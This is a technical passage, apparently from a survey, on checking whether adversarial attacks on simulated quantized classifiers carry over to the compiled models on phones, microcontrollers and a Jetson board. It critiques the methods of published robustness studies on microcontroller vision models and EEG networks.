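Most of the attacks described so far ran on a floating-point simulation of the quantized model. Users and attackers use the compiled model, which runs on a phone, a car's computer or a microcontroller. The compiled model can classify an image differently from the simulation, so an evaluator needs to check whether adversarial inputs found in the simulation also work on the device.

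### Where the device departs from the simulation

On a device, a routine called a kernel multiplies a layer's 8-bit integers and adds the products. The addition is rarely a problem, because integers give the same sum in any order. Chen (2026) calculates in *The Integer Alibi* that a 32-bit accumulator cannot overflow until a layer adds about 130,000 products. Some processors, however, first add pairs of products in 16 bits, where the largest possible value is 32,767. If each product is 200 × 100, the sum should be 40,000, but these processors record 32,767.

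Differences usually arise after the summation, when the kernel multiplies the sum by a scale and rounds the result. For example, a sum of 2,450 and a scale of 0.01 give 24.5, which becomes 24 if the kernel rounds ties to the nearest even number and 25 if it rounds them away from zero. A kernel that stores the scale as a binary fraction slightly below 0.01 gets 24.4999 and rounds it to 24 under either rule.

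Differences this small can change predictions. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran the same 8-bit ResNet-50 file, with identical scales, on several processors. Two processors that used the same kernel predicted the same class for all 1,000 test images. When the kernels differed, the predictions agreed on only 958 to 965 images. The full-precision version's predictions agreed on all 1,000 images for every pair of processors tested. Accuracy scores largely failed to show the disagreements between 8-bit predictions. The GPU and the CPU on one board disagreed on 39 images, but their accuracies were 76.2% and 75.0%.

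The order of operations can differ too. *QFT* (2022) criticises the usual simulation for following the full-precision network, with quantizers inserted, instead of the network that the chip will run. Nagel and colleagues describe several places where this matters:

- Batch normalization rescales each channel of a layer's output, and engineers usually fold this rescaling into the weights before deployment. Suppose a weight is 0.30, the rescaling factor is 1.7 and the quantizer's step is 0.25. Folding first gives 0.51, which rounds to 0.50. Rounding first gives 0.25, which the rescaling turns into 0.425.
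- Many chips apply the activation function before they round a layer's output. A simulation that rounds both before and after it has one quantizer too many.
- Average pooling needs its own rounding step, because the average of several integers is often not an integer.

Some software also runs part of a network in floating point or replaces the quantizer. When Shin compiled an object detector for a DEEPX chip, the compiler put only the early layers on the chip and left the rest in floating point on the host processor. A Qualcomm chip did not use the scales in Shin's ResNet-50 file, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5% without an error message. Qualcomm's own quantization tool restored it to 73.5%. An evaluator who ran only attacked images on that chip could have attributed the drop to the attack.

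Close agreement is possible when a model specifies every operation in integers. *JOMP* (2026), on video compression with neural networks, reports that its integer model decoded video identically on every GPU and CPU tested, and that its compression performance was within 0.3 percentage points of the simulation's. Restricting the scales to powers of two is simpler but less reliable. Chen used this method to make two kernels on one GPU agree exactly, but when Shin tried it on two different processors, agreement fell from 958 images to 919 or 869, depending on how the scales were rounded.

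### Attack the simulation, then check the device

*Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) distinguishes quantization error, the change that rounding makes to the full-precision result, from simulation error, the difference between the simulated and the integer result. A robustness test on a simulation measures the effect of the first. To find out whether the second matters, an evaluator can run the same inputs on both models:

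```
build the simulation from the exported model, with the same
    weights, scales, folded layers and floating-point parts
attack the simulation, and save the images in the device's input format
run the clean and the attacked images on both models
report agreement on clean images and on attacked images
for each attacked image that fools only the simulation:
    continue the attack, testing every new image on the device
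```

The last step prevents a bias in favour of the device. Suppose the results for 1,000 attacked images are:

| | Device correct | Device wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation correct | 285 | 15 |
| Simulation wrong | 35 | 665 |

The simulation has 30% robust accuracy and the device has 32%. But on 35 images, the attack stopped as soon as it had fooled the simulation, while the device still classified them correctly. If the evaluator continues the attack and the device misclassifies 30 of them, its robust accuracy falls to 29%. The evaluator can continue by pushing each image further into the wrong class on the simulation, or by starting a gradient-free attack on the device from that image. Devices are often slow, but only these 35 images need the extra work.

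Two models that agree on clean images may disagree on attacked ones. Chen replaced one kernel with another in a language model. Given the same inputs, each layer's outputs differed by at most the smallest spacing of the number format, yet none of 64 generated texts matched in full. The choices that changed were mostly those where the two highest logits were nearly equal. An attack that stops at its first success also produces images whose two highest logits are nearly equal, so a small difference in arithmetic could restore the correct class. An attack with a fixed budget that keeps raising the loss should produce images that are more often still misclassified on the device.

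### Three vision models for microcontrollers

In *David and Goliath* (2024), Miguel Costa and Sandro Pinto tested image classifiers small enough for a microcontroller, which may have only a few megabytes of memory. The models classified CIFAR-10 images, detected whether a person was present, and recognised diseases of coffee plants. Costa and Pinto used post-training quantization to make 16-bit and 8-bit versions of each model, then tested the models with ten attacks. They ran the gradient-free attacks directly on every model, but ran the gradient attacks only on the full-precision models and transferred the resulting images to the quantized ones.

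The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the average L2 size of the transferred changes, with pixels from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Full precision | 16-bit | 8-bit | L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 88.2% | 87.5% | |
| Square Attack, L∞, direct | 6.1% | 16.4% | 82.3% | |
| Square Attack, L∞, transferred | 6.1% | 37.4% | 29.9% | 0.65 |
| DeepFool, transferred | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% | 0.08 |
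| JSMA, transferred | 0.0% | 22.4% | 34.0% | 0.73 |
| AutoAttack, transferred | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% | 0.17 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L∞, transferred | 0.0% | 0.3% | 5.6% | 0.26 |

The direct Square Attack, which tries random squares and keeps those that lower the model's margin, wrongly made the 8-bit model look extremely robust. Images made for the full-precision model under the same budget reduced the 8-bit model's accuracy by 52 points more than the direct attack did. The direct attack therefore missed adversarial inputs for more than half of the test images. Transferred images were also more effective on the other two tasks, where they left 67.7% and 59.9% accuracy, compared with 86.0% and 78.7% under direct attacks.

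Rounded output scores may be one cause. If a model rounds its class probabilities to multiples of 1/256, with 255/256 as the largest value, every probability above about 0.994 becomes 255/256. With two competing classes, 0.994 corresponds to a margin of about 5.1 between their logits. An attack that cut the margin from 12 to 6 would leave the score unchanged and would discard its progress. Images made by attacking the full-precision model avoid this problem because that attack uses finer scores.

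Costa and Pinto attribute such failures to gradient masking. They estimated the CIFAR-10 models' gradients from small input changes and found that 70% of the entries were zero at full precision, 73% at 16 bits and 88% at 8 bits. The increase at 8 bits fits their explanation, but 70% is surprising for a full-precision model and is probably due partly to the estimation method. If the model is nearly certain of its answer, a tiny input change may alter the probability too little for 32-bit arithmetic to record. The percentages also don't show what gradients an STE would give, since the STE does not depend on an activation crossing a threshold.

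Input rounding is a simpler explanation for the contrast between DeepFool and JSMA. DeepFool's average L2 change of 0.08, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by only about 0.4 grey levels. If the 8-bit input quantizer has a step of one grey level, it removes most of that change. JSMA changes some values by 0.2, or 51 grey levels, which is far too much for rounding to remove. AutoAttack's budget was 0.004, almost exactly one grey level, and its images transferred very well.

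DeepFool also did poorly on the 16-bit model, probably because it stops just beyond the class boundary. The attack was set to overshoot by only 0.8%, so even a slight shift of the boundary could put an image back in its correct class. Input rounding can't explain the poor result, because the 16-bit model's input steps should be far smaller than a grey level.

### Can a gradient attack be applied to an integer model?

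Costa and Pinto argue that an attacker can't compute gradients directly on the integer model. The format they used, TensorFlow Lite Micro, divides bits between whole numbers and fractions differently for each layer, and even for a layer's inputs, outputs and weights. In their view, an attacker would have to convert everything to floating point before computing a gradient, which amounts to testing transferred images. They also consider the straight-through estimator (STE) inapplicable to this format.

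The compiled model does not supply gradients, but the rest of the argument is too strong. Having a different scale in every layer does not prevent a gradient-based attack, because a simulation can give each tensor its own quantizer and use the STE for all of them. The evaluator needs only the weights, scales and zero points, which a white-box attacker has under Costa and Pinto's definition. Attacking this simulation is still a kind of transfer, since the device's arithmetic may differ slightly from the simulation's. But it differs greatly from attacking the full-precision model, because it accounts for rounding both when computing the changes to an image and when testing the result.

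For *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) collected 244 compiled TensorFlow Lite models from Android apps and automatically rebuilt 226 of them in a form that supports gradients. On nine classifiers with public test data, each rebuilt model's accuracy was within 1.4 points of the original's. Gradient attacks on the rebuilt models fooled the originals far more often than attacks on similar models did. The models were for phones, and not all were quantized, but the result makes it hard to treat the lack of gradients in a compiled file as protection.

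### Are 8-bit models farther from the class boundary?

Costa and Pinto claim that images lie farther from the class boundary as precision falls, based mainly on results from the Boundary Attack. On CIFAR-10, that attack left accuracy between 6.5% and 8.0% at every precision, while the average L2 change to the images was 0.19 at full precision, 0.21 at 16 bits and 1.38 at 8 bits. For the coffee images, the average change rose from 7.15 at full precision to 25.56 at 8 bits.

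A weaker search would also produce larger distances, and the transferred images provide a way to check for this. AutoAttack could change each CIFAR-10 value by at most 0.004, which limits the L2 change to about 0.22 per image. These images reduced the 8-bit model's accuracy from 87.5% to 9.8%, so at least 77.7% of all test images have a class boundary within about 0.22. The Boundary Attack's average distance was 1.38, more than six times that limit. On the coffee images, AutoAttack's average change was 2.87, about a ninth of the Boundary Attack's, and it reduced accuracy to 9.5%.

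Costa and Pinto's attack setup makes this kind of error likely. They tuned each attack to push the full-precision model's accuracy below random guessing, then reused the settings on the quantized models. They considered tuning the attacks separately for each bit-width but decided that it would take more engineering effort. Settings that are sufficient at full precision may leave an attack unfinished at 8 bits. In an extreme case, ZOO's average change to the inputs of the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model was zero by every measure, and accuracy stayed at 87.5%.

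Costa and Pinto also cite DeepFool as evidence, because its images fooled the full-precision model more often than the 8-bit model at the same distance. But DeepFool had searched for the full-precision model's decision boundary. Images made just beyond the 8-bit model's boundary might fool the full-precision model less often than the 8-bit model, and they did not test this.

Their claim about distance therefore does not hold, at least not at the size their measurements suggest. A small difference remains possible, since AutoAttack left the 8-bit model 2.7 points more accurate than the full-precision one, but adversarial images normally lose some of their effect when transferred between models. This result also casts doubt on their finding that the gradients of the full-precision and 8-bit CIFAR-10 models had a cosine similarity of 0.00. If the gradients were perpendicular, a gradient attack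 on one model should have transferred poorly to the other.

The tests of defences have similar problems. After adversarial training with PGD, the CIFAR-10 model had 69.3% accuracy on AutoAttack images at full precision and 73.2% at 8 bits, so the benefit seems to survive quantization. But the direct Boundary Attack reduced accuracy to 18.5% at full precision and only to 79.5% at 8 bits. The same attack reduced accuracy to 17.3% on another 8-bit model with a related form of adversarial training, so its search probably failed on the first 8-bit model. Costa and Pinto tested input-cleaning defences only on images made for undefended models, so their results don't show how the defences would perform against an attacker who knows about the cleaning.

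### EEG networks and transfer efficiency

In *AERIAL* (September 2026), Rehman and Shafique attacked simulated 8-bit networks directly and then checked one version on a device. They used two small convolutional networks, EEGNet and ShallowConvNet, which distinguish four kinds of imagined movement. For comparison, they also pruned the networks, removing 30%, 50% or 70% of the weights and then retraining.

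To compare direct and transferred attacks, they define transfer efficiency as

TE = (clean accuracy − accuracy under transfer) / (clean accuracy − accuracy under direct attack).

All three accuracies are for the same target model. A transfer efficiency of 1 means that images made on another model lower accuracy as much as a direct attack does. The 8-bit PTQ version of EEGNet, for example, had 57.42% accuracy on clean images, 22.57% under direct PGD and 22.78% on images made on the full-precision network. Its transfer efficiency is 34.64 / 34.85, or 0.994.

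The table shows EEGNet's results at ε = 0.005, with transfer from the full-precision network.

| EEGNet version | Clean accuracy | Direct PGD | Transfer efficiency | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 57.39% | 22.83% | | |
| 8-bit PTQ | 57.42% | 22.57% | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| 8-bit QAT | 57.45% | 22.52% | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| 50% pruned | 58.38% | 23.60% | 0.963 | 0.921 |
| 70% pruned | 25.96% | 24.01% | not given | not given |

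Quantization made almost no difference to any of these measures. Attacks transferred in the other direction, from the 8-bit networks to full precision, with an efficiency of 0.997. Transfer efficiency can detect a change that direct accuracy does not show. The 50% pruned network's accuracy under PGD was close to the others', but attacks transferred to it less well. On ShallowConvNet, the efficiency was 0.897 for 50% pruning, compared with 0.979 for PTQ.

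Transfer efficiency can also show that a direct attack has failed. For the Square Attack on the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model in *David and Goliath*, it is (87.5 − 29.9) / (87.5 − 82.3), or about 11. A value well above 1 means the direct attack missed many adversarial inputs. Both attacks must have the same budget for this comparison. The ratio becomes unstable when the direct attack barely lowers accuracy, because the denominator is then close to zero. A value near 1 is less informative when both attacks have reduced accuracy to its lowest possible level.

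The 70% pruned network has the highest accuracy under PGD in the table, 1.2 points above full precision, but its clean accuracy is barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. PGD caused errors on about 8% of the inputs the pruned network had classified correctly, compared with 60% for the full-precision network. Rehman and Shafique treat the pruned network as a failure of compression and draw no conclusion about robustness from it.

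They then ran the PTQ models on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with a GPU, using NVIDIA's TensorRT software.

| | EEGNet | ShallowConvNet |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction on clean inputs | 97.42% | 94.91% |
| Same prediction on PGD inputs | 97.84% | 94.98% |
| Change in clean accuracy on the device | −0.23 points | −0.93 points |
| Change in PGD accuracy on the device | +0.19 points | +0.54 points |

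Agreement was no lower on attacked inputs than on clean ones. This may be because PGD used its whole perturbation budget and pushed many inputs well past the decision boundary, whereas DeepFool stops close to it. The changes in predictions mostly cancelled out, so accuracy moved by less than a percentage point.

This is good evidence that the simulation predicted the device's behaviour, but the device was not running a fully integer model. TensorRT used 8-bit arithmetic where it could and full precision elsewhere, including in one of EEGNet's convolutions. That fallback may have made it easier for the device's results to match the simulation's. It probably also explains why the 8-bit version of EEGNet took about twice as long to run as the full-precision one. The device test covered only PTQ and one training run per person.

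Rehman and Shafique's study as a whole is also limited to one dataset, two small networks, one 8-bit scheme and gradient-based attacks. They changed the recordings after standardising them in software, so the results do not show whether anyone could produce the same changes at the electrodes. The results also do not cover lower bit-widths, where a simulation's gradients are less reliable and each rounding difference on the device moves an activation by a larger step.
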